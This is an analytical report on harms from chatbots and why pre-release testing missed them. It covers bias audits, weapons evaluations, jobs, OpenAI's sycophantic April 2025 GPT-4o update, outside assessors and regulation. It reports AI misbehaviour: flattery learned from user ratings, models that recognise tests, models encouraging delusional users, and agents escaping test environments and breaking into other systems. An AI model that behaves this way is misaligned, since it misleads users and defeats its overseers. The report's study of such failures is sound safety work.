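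There is good evidence that safeguards explain most of this absence. The early version of GPT-4, which had few safeguards, wrote hate speech when testers pushed it to. xAI in effect tested this by accident in July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages on X, while ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had no such episode that week. xAI apologised and said that for 16 hours faulty instructions, including one not to fear offending the "politically correct", had led Grok to echo extremist posts.

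Developers were right about what a model would write without safeguards. It is less clear how much harm the abusive text would have done. A user can close the app if a chatbot insults them in private, but Grok's posts on X reached people who had never asked it anything.

### Bias

In their model cards, developers of open models warned about bias more than anything else, but a user can seldom see it in a single conversation. For example, "ECE" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If ChatGPT more often assumes education when someone asking for simple ECE projects has a woman's name, each user still gets a plausible list and has no reason to complain, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many replies.

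In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT's replies change with the user's first name. They took the opening messages of real conversations, generated replies to each under different names, and used a language model to judge the differences. It found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of replies. The rate was highest for stories, at above 2% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. Replies to men and women, and to people with names typical of different races, did not differ significantly in quality.

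Training helped here too. On the tasks and models that Eloundou and colleagues compared, bias was roughly 3 to 12 times greater before reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for preferred answers. Their results on race are less certain, because the model's judgements of racial stereotypes matched people's less closely. A test that changes only the name also can't detect bias against the way someone writes.

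Independent researchers have since looked for bias in decisions about other people. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five current models on job applications, loan applications and emergency patients that differed only in the person's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant at the stricter threshold the researchers used because one or two would pass the usual threshold by chance. In the main comparison, applicants with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than applicants with White names on a five-point scale, with a plausible range of 0.002 to 0.092. Being listed first improved a candidate's position in a ranking of four by 0.11 places, an effect about as large as, or larger than, any the researchers found for race or gender.

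The researchers also checked whether their method could have missed a real bias. They added artificial gaps to some of the rankings and tried to recover them. They recovered almost all of a large gap, but couldn't reliably distinguish a gap a fifth as big from zero. Their result is therefore good evidence against large disparities on these tasks, but weak evidence against small ones. Few audits include such a check, although a finding of no bias is hard to interpret without one.

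A second problem is that models can often detect that they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models four applications that were identical except for the names, and later asked what the request was for. 89% of the models' answers identified it as a test of fairness or bias. The researchers therefore relied on rankings of applications that also varied in quality, where the figure was only 2%.

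Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, had strong reason to expect bias because American doctors treat pain less in patients from racial minorities than in White patients, and models learn from text that reflects this. Across 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons in their larger study showed a reliable difference, but their smaller study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids, which would be serious if real. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White male patient got the high opioid dose in 6% of answers from one configuration and 93% from another.

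Results are less reassuring when researchers change how people write. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two small open models. Each prompt was a question about whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer was breaking the law. They signalled the user's race through a name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement.

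Names made almost no difference between Black and White users on average, but dialect often did. With OLMo 2, one of the open models, rewriting a question in African American English changed the outcome by anywhere from -8% to +8%, depending on the task. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two ways of signalling race led to opposite conclusions about which group did better. If the direction found with most signals is taken as correct, a researcher who used only one signal would have got the direction wrong about a third of the time.

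OLMo 2 never predicted that someone writing in African American English was Black, so its responses apparently depended on the wording. But a user who gets worse legal advice because of how they write is worse off whether or not the model has inferred their race.

Several other studies also find that dialect matters:

- *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 5–16 percentage points on one test and 7–20 on another when questions were in Singaporean or African American English. These figures are probably too high, because they cover only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. Asking such questions again in any wording would turn up some errors.
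- *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) found that Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, gave worse answers to prompts in minority dialects of English, especially if they contained typing errors.
- *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that models stereotyped dialect speakers, and did so more when told outright that someone spoke a dialect than when shown the dialect itself.

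Names may also be too weak a signal in job applications. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés that still contained subtle cultural details. The models tended to rank eight groups of applicants in a similar order, with agreement between 0.42 and 0.73 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). This is evidence of a shared bias, but models can agree on an order even when the gaps between groups are tiny.

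A developer also cannot easily show that its chatbot is fairer than a rival's. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten tests on ten leading models and found that the tests could detect bias but mostly ranked the models differently.

Large gaps based on a name alone now look unlikely in the tasks researchers have tested, and training probably explains part of the improvement. For dialect, the problem is mostly measurement. Researchers can show that answers differ, but they have not followed users to see whether anyone missed a doctor's appointment or asked for too low a salary as a result.

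### Weapons

OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 compared it with a search engine as a source of information about weapons. The company's tests now focus more on practical laboratory skill, because theory alone is rarely enough to make a biological weapon. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 with questions about why an experiment had failed and how to fix it, including problems that people normally learn to solve only by doing the work. Every model OpenAI compared beat the typical expert's score of 22.1% on a set of virology questions, but none reached the experts' 54% on a set about published laboratory methods.

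OpenAI also gave outside testers access before release. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that a late version of GPT-5.5 outscored all the human experts on knowledge tests. The model generally refused to give detailed practical help with dangerous requests, but SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get round the refusals. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found no broad increase in dangerous biological ability compared with a version of GPT-5 from which OpenAI had removed the refusals.

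OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a rating that triggers extra safeguards. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives an Instant model the same rating for the first time. Several companies had already added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

The best-known public cases of attackers using chatbots involve ordinary explosives. Police said the soldier who blew up a Tesla outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. Federal investigators said the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, that May had used an AI chat program for similar research. Both men died, and several other people were injured. It isn't clear that either man learned anything he couldn't have found with a search engine. Neither attack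 caused anything close to the mass casualties that developers' tests for biological risks are meant to help prevent.

ASIS International's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* quotes a report backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, which separates the harm that AI already does from risks that "have not yet materialized". A few years without such harm can't show whether it is only delayed, as "yet" suggests. If terrorists carried out a major biological or chemical attack once every 20 years on average, the chance of a four-year period without one would be about 82%. If chatbots doubled the rate of attacks, the chance would still be about 67%, so four years without an attack would be unsurprising in either case. Tests of what models can do, and of how easily people can get past their safeguards, are much better evidence of the danger.

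Testers did not find autonomous misbehaviour in GPT-4. By 2026 it had appeared in developers' own test environments, but not through consumer use. In the most notable case, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during an evaluation.

### Jobs

In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI warned that its models might automate some jobs and displace workers, and expected this to affect even jobs that require years of experience. It gave no number or date, so almost any later figure for job losses would be consistent with the warning.

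The Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and its partner RAISE US reported in November 2026 that white-collar employment in the United States was 1.5 million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend. According to Axios, white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the 1.5 million shortfall to slower hiring rather than layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

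The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed trend. Suppose a country had 40 million white-collar jobs just before the pandemic. If they grew by 1.5% a year, there would be 44.4 million after seven years, but at 1% a year there would be 42.9 million. Overestimating the trend by half a percentage point would therefore create an apparent shortfall of 1.5 million jobs even if AI had no effect.

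The timing is also consistent with other causes. The decline began about five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have reorganised their work around it. Interest rates had been rising since March 2022, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. AI may have added to the decline later, but the total doesn't show how much.

Job losses should be easier to detect in call centres, because answering customers' questions is close to what chatbots do. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in October 2026 that call centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, which had followed more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left for other jobs went into customer service, sales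 or office work, usually for less pay.

Yet the industry has kept growing in some places. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* says that Philippine call centre employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million. This is weak evidence about AI, because most of that period came before chatbots could have had much effect. But the Philippine industry association also counted about 60,000 new jobs in 2025. Both sets of figures can be right if companies are cutting support staff in rich countries faster than they are hiring elsewhere.

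Economists disagree about why offshore call centres have held up. Fortune cites research in which AI raised hourly productivity by an average of 14%. If customers made the same number of calls, a centre with that gain would need about 12% fewer workers. But cheaper service can lead companies to offer more of it. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that AI also makes it easier to trade labour between countries by lowering the language barrier. If so, some jobs lost at American call centres may go to people abroad who use AI. Others think the technology isn't good enough to replace the workers.

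To tell a wrong forecast from a delayed harm, researchers need to compare workers whose jobs AI can do with similar workers whose jobs it can't. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University found in American payroll records that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed, after allowing for firm-wide changes. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly. In Denmark, by contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations up to 2024.

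A delayed harm would first appear as a fall in junior jobs, because a company can stop hiring long before it dismisses anyone. The Burning Glass Institute says AI is making office careers harder to enter, while also opening new routes between jobs for people who can reach them. The American and Danish results could both be right if employers respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners and leaving existing staff alone. On this evidence, it is more likely that job losses are at an early stage than that the forecast was wrong, but nobody knows how far they will go.

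Even a good comparison can't separate the effects of the public's use of ChatGPT from those of the AI tools that employers buy, which account for most call centre automation. Individual victims are also hard to identify. A graduate who applies for 50 jobs and gets none can't know whether a chatbot is doing the work, and when a job is never advertised, there are no rejected applicants to find.

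## Why did checks before release miss some harms?

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users, and four days later the company began withdrawing it. Its responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The BBC reported that one response praised a user for deciding to stop taking medication.

Before the release, OpenAI ran safety tests on the update, had its own experts talk to it and tried it on a small group of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, gives an unusually detailed account of what these checks found and why the company launched anyway.

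### The GPT-4o update

In post-training, OpenAI uses several reward signals to score the model's answers on things like correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

A new signal can change the chatbot's behaviour even if the old ones stay the same. Suppose a user asks about putting their savings into a food truck. A frank answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on the thumbs signal, while a gushing answer scores 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the frank answer scores higher overall, 7.7 to 5.4. If each signal counts for half, the gushing answer scores higher, 7 to 6.5.

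OpenAI didn't publish the actual weights of its training signals, but it believed that the changes had together weakened the main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early view was that together they had made the model more sycophantic. It didn't say how much each contributed.

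The table shows the checks that OpenAI used.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sets of test questions | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | Mostly direct harm by a malicious user | Did not stop the launch |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful | Some testers thought it felt "slightly off" |
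| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI tested answers to questions about suicide and health. It also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance, but neither had become part of the release process. Researchers at Anthropic had already published a test for sycophancy in December 2022, so OpenAI wouldn't have had to invent one.

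The trial with users was also less independent than it looked, because OpenAI judged the update partly by users' thumbs ratings and had just trained the model to earn better ones. The New York Times later reported, citing four employees, that people in the trial were more likely to come back to this version every day. Flattery could well have that effect, so the company may have counted the fault in the update's favour.

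OpenAI then had to choose between good numbers and a few testers' feeling that something was wrong. It went with the numbers, which it later called "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a programmer who commented on OpenAI's account, thought this was the biggest mistake. But the testers hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem either. Nobody had asked them to look for it, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

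The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI hadn't announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle.

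The rollback removed an unusually bad version of ChatGPT, but the version OpenAI restored was not necessarily safe. Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before the update. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his death. If it did, the update could not have been the cause.

### Why testers look in the wrong place

A missing test is an easy mistake to correct. Other harms got past developers for reasons that one more test wouldn't fix.

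Most tests score a single answer or a short exchange, but some harms emerge only in long conversations. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and Anthropic used simulated situations that often ran to many turns. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's view that such tests are likely to catch behaviour that ordinary testing before release would miss. These tests did catch such behaviour: models from both companies sometimes ended up encouraging simulated users who seemed to have delusions, often after resisting at first. But long conversations are hard to test thoroughly. Trying ten possible user messages at each of six turns would require a million conversations.

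The choice of experts also matters. OpenAI suspected that how it recruited testers for GPT-4 favoured risks that academics and AI companies had in mind. Its later choices were similar. For GPT-5, OpenAI lists outside tests of long autonomous work, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. The *GPT-4o system card* describes outside tests of the model's ability to act autonomously, which took place after the public had the text version. The people who tried out the April update by hand were experienced model designers. A psychiatrist might have asked how so much praise would affect someone in a manic episode.

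Inviting the right experts isn't enough. GPT-4's testers included education specialists, but its system card had no section on schools. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues more generally that red teaming depends on the imagination of the people doing it, because they choose the prompts, the setting and the dangers to look for.

People also changed how they used chatbots after release. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons from the April update was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much even a year earlier. This fits the growing share of messages unrelated to work. But the change only partly excuses OpenAI, because in 2021 DeepMind's researchers had imagined a lonely user looking for a therapist, and OpenAI itself had written about users' bonds with GPT-4o eight months before the update.

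Ready-made tests often don't resemble real use. In its 2022 post on misuse, OpenAI complained that academic tests were too narrow (measuring only gender bias in occupations, for example) or too broad (putting everything under "toxicity"). Many used multiple-choice questions, or prompts in a style that real customers didn't use.

### Harms that are not in the text

Some harms come from chatbot answers that have nothing wrong with them. A good essay on *Macbeth* can pass every safety test and still do harm when a student hands it in. So can a short story when it is one of 500 that a magazine has to read. Developers could not find these harms by examining the answers, because the damage is to the school or the magazine.

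OpenAI understood this in principle. It wrote in 2022 that fully automated copywriting could be good for its users and bad for everyone who has to read the results. It also said that its internal studies of social impact had "often raised more questions than answers", and that it lacked a good understanding of its models' net effect on work.

Some of these harms are not difficult to find, though. Before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI could have spent an afternoon having twenty teachers try it on their own assignments and say which ones still tested anything. This would have given schools some warning, even if it didn't reveal how much less students would learn.

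### Rare events

Some dangerous conversations are so rare that an ordinary trial contains almost none. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A tester who read 10,000 typical messages would expect to find one.

Trials that measure average satisfaction are even less sensitive. OpenAI didn't say how many people tried the April update before launch, but suppose it was 50,000. The company later estimated that 0.07% of users show such signs in a week, so about 35 of those people might have been in danger. If all 35 had disliked the new model, the approval rate would have fallen by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even that small drop might not have occurred, because people with delusions may like a chatbot that agrees with them.

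Developers can get round this by collecting difficult conversations and testing on those, as OpenAI does for mental health, but someone has to know which conversations to collect. A test that uses only one wording of a question may also badly misjudge the danger. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports an experiment in which another model rewrote harmful requests in 25 different ways. Some rewrites changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A change of two orders of magnitude would turn a failure that happens once in 100,000 tries into one that happens once in 1,000.

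The researchers also found that they could use efficient estimates for many requests to accurately predict the risk from requests they hadn't tried. That should help with rare failures on familiar kinds of request, but I expect it to help less when people start using a chatbot for something new.

Users noticed the flattery within days of the April update, so rarity doesn't explain why the trial missed it. The smaller group in the trial had presumably received much the same replies. A single flattering answer can seem deserved, and the pattern became obvious once people compared screenshots online.

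### Commercial pressure

The evidence that competition has shortened testing is fairly good, although most of it comes from unnamed employees and outside testers. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had less time with OpenAI's o3 than with the earlier o1. METR warned that its results might be less complete, and that testing a model's abilities before release is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

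More testing time would not have helped with the April update, because OpenAI had no sycophancy test to run. Commercial pressure may have mattered more in the choice of what to measure. A company that depends on repeat use will have good data on whether people return, but it has to make a special effort to find out whether using the product is good for them.

In 2022 OpenAI argued that safety and usefulness often go together, but acknowledged that they don't always. Its customers greatly preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, which was also less likely to produce harmful or false text. Flattery is an exception, because the people it puts at risk may prefer a chatbot that flatters them.

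### The case for learning from public use

OpenAI's defence of iterative deployment is that no amount of testing would have found everything. Reconstructed from its statements over the years, the argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can predict all the ways people will use a general-purpose model, so some harms will appear only after release.
2. If a developer releases weaker models first, and to few people, those harms appear while the damage is still limited.
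3. The developer notices them soon enough to act.
4. It fixes what it finds and applies the lessons to later, more powerful models.
5. Holding models back would be worse, because society would then have to adapt to a powerful model all at once.

If all five are true, releasing models in steps should cause less total harm than keeping each one in the laboratory until it seems safe.

**Some harms appear only in use.** This premise is well supported, since even GPT-3's relatively few customers misused it in ways that OpenAI hadn't expected. Critics can reply that companies also apply it to harms they could have found before release, such as flattery by chatbots, because it was already known that people like being flattered.

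Developers had a reasonable defence for not running a long trial on every risk, but it doesn't excuse leaving out a sycophancy test that a computer could run in a few hours. DeepMind's researchers listed 21 risks in 2021. Defenders may say that the ones that mattered are easier to pick out in hindsight, and that a developer that studied all 21 thoroughly would release nothing for years.

Early damage is limited only if a release starts small. OpenAI first offered GPT-3 as a private beta, but ChatGPT was open to the public from the start, and the April update reached all its users within two days. Even the early stage of such a release can involve more people than most medicines ever reach.

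Users also haven't agreed to take part in a test. A patient in a drug trial learns about the known risks and signs a form, and an independent committee can stop the trial. ChatGPT's users didn't know the model had changed. The usual answer is that they know chatbots make mistakes, they get a useful product, and they can stop using it. It would also be absurd to make people sign a form for every software update.

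That answer is fairly convincing when the user is an adult who wants a recipe, but much less so when the user is a 15-year-old in distress. It doesn't apply at all to third parties, such as the target of a romance scam, who never accepted any terms of use. OpenAI partly conceded this after the April update, when it said it would sometimes add an "alpha" phase in which willing users try a model first.

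**The developer notices in time.** The April update is the best evidence for this premise. OpenAI recognised the problem within about three days and had undone the change within five. But flattery is visible in a single reply, and users complained about it loudly. Students are unlikely to notice, let alone report, that they have learned less algebra than they would have without ChatGPT. The Turkish trial that measured this began almost a year after ChatGPT's release. If a harm takes longer to develop than a model stays on sale, the developer may never get evidence it can act on.

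This objection applies more to how companies have practised iterative deployment than to the idea itself. A developer can gather the missing evidence. For example, it could keep a randomly chosen 5% of consenting users on the old model for three months and survey both groups about loneliness, sleep and time with friends. OpenAI's month-long trial with MIT shows that the company can organise this kind of study. It would slow the launch, and the users kept on the old model would miss any improvements in the new one.

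**The developer fixes what it finds.** Outsiders mostly have to take the company's word for this, because the company holds the conversations, decides what to look for and chooses what to publish. OpenAI, for example, began publishing regular threat reports more than a year after it released ChatGPT.

Companies have a good reason not to hand over the logs, because they contain people's secrets. Giving researchers all of them would raise a similar privacy concern to giving 20 million chats to the New York Times' lawyers. It would be better for independent people to examine the data inside the company and publish what they find, and the new outside assessors may do roughly this.

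A fix can also cost the company customers, as the protests over the replacement of GPT-4o suggest.

The last premise, that waiting would be worse, is the hardest to test because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had waited. Schools would probably have had an even harder time if their first chatbot had been GPT-5. But ChatGPT's arrival was hardly gradual for them, and an early release can make rivals hurry, as OpenAI's own forecasters suggested before GPT-4.

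The argument works well for harms that are quick, visible and reversible. It is weak for harms that build up slowly or affect people who don't use the product, and developers have done little to create the signals that would strengthen it.

### New tests

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality as possible reasons to stop a launch, even when it could not measure them exactly and user trials looked good. In its GPT-5 system card, published that August, OpenAI reported a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main model, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests.

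These changes address the gaps that the April 2025 update exposed. It's less clear whether failing the tests would automatically block a launch, because OpenAI hasn't published a sycophancy score that would stop a release. OpenAI has promised to act on "qualitative signals", but the same people who overruled their testers in April 2025 still make the decision. They now have a strong reason to listen to those testers.

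Test scores also can't show whether fewer people come to harm. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes the company's current methods for checking whether models behave as intended, including fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI explains the limits of each. One difficulty with fixed tests is that a model may recognise that it is being tested.

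Simulated deployment, which OpenAI used to estimate how often GPT-5.5 would write abusive replies, comes closest to real use. It removes much of the guesswork about what people ask. But the new model writes only the last reply in each conversation, so the method doesn't show how that model would have influenced the user over 50 messages.

### Outside assessors

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so assessors will study the confidential material and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require some sensitive findings to be redacted. It also cites Irene Solaiman, policy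 chief at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, who said that assessors' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

OpenAI followed a month later. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that will examine how well its models are aligned, as well as its safeguards and monitoring.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published the terms of its pilot assessment at OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks at the company from early December, reviewing tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). They can read the models' unedited reasoning and many transcripts from earlier tests. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access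 and can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models used only inside the company. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

Transluce says this arrangement is not comparable to the employee-like access that Sam Altman promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

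The April update gives some support to Von Arx's complaint. The best evidence of a problem was a few employees' unease, and an assessor who saw only test results would have been reassured. Better access would still leave a gap, because the assessors' announced subjects concern what models do and how well companies monitor them, not whether users become lonelier or students learn less. Transluce's six weeks have barely begun, so it's too early to say whether the OpenAI scheme works.

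### Regulators

Regulators can demand information that a company would rather not share. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion-like chatbots for harm to children. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

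The FTC is using its general power to act against unfair and deceptive practices. This lets it punish a company that misleads people about safety, but it has no list of tests that a chatbot must pass before release.

The European Union has more specific powers. According to The Next Web, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other systems.

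We don't yet know whether these powers prevent harm. They may also do more about dramatic dangers than ordinary ones. The code of practice that many developers have signed under the EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. None of these covers a student using a chatbot to avoid learning fractions. Developers must consider other risks too, but have more discretion over which ones.

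### Can developers get better at foresight?

Some research groups are trying to improve the first step, which is thinking of what might go wrong. *RiskLens* (2026) describes several existing tools, including Farsight, which takes the instructions a programmer is writing for an AI product and finds reports of past incidents involving something similar. This should help people avoid repeating known mistakes, but it can't do much about slow harms, which seldom get into incident databases.

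Other researchers use language models to suggest risks. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports on ten workshops with 54 people, some of whom had an AI assistant. For a companion chatbot, teams with the assistant listed 48% more items, including benefits and ways of preventing harm, but only 20% more risks (96, compared with 80). Experts rated the risks from assisted teams as more plausible and more severe, but no more novel. For a medical system that allocates kidneys, the assistant did little to improve quality.

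The people in the workshops thought of risks to society and long-term risks more often than the AI did, which was an important advantage. The AI mostly suggested ways the model might fail. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI, because teams preferred to think for themselves first and turn to it when they got stuck.

Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, tried to get a broader range of suggested risks by simulating many different people. Their program starts with a few roles, such as developer, user and regulator, and asks a model playing each role who else the chatbot might affect. It then repeats the question with the new roles. The program links the roles into a network, mostly within clusters of similar roles, with a few links between clusters. Each simulated person reads the risks that its neighbours have listed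 and adds its own. The program can then give priority to risks from roles, such as parent or pharmacist, that connect otherwise separate groups.

The researchers then gave lists of risks to 11 teams of young chatbot users, 40 people in all, mostly from non-Western backgrounds. Six teams started from the program's list and five from a list by AI practitioners. All the teams worked out what each harm might lead to.

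| Average per team | Program's list | Practitioners' list |
|---|---|---|
| All risks | 21.1 | 15.6 |
| Immediate consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second-order consequences | 8.7 | 5.2 |
| Third-order consequences | 7.2 | 5.2 |

The whole increase in listed risks was in indirect consequences, which is encouraging because developers miss those most often. But 11 teams is a small sample, and one unusually talkative team could shift an average by a few risks. A longer list also isn't necessarily a better forecast, and nobody has yet checked whether the extra risks come true.

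The evidence that the program identifies new risks is weaker. Zhou and colleagues compared the automated methods' results with 244 risks that practitioners had listed in earlier workshops, and found matches for 108 of them. They scored novelty only on those matches, so practitioners had also thought of every risk that received a novelty score. The risk with the highest score was a simulated parent's worry that users would develop an unhealthy over-reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI had already named overreliance in the GPT-4 system card.
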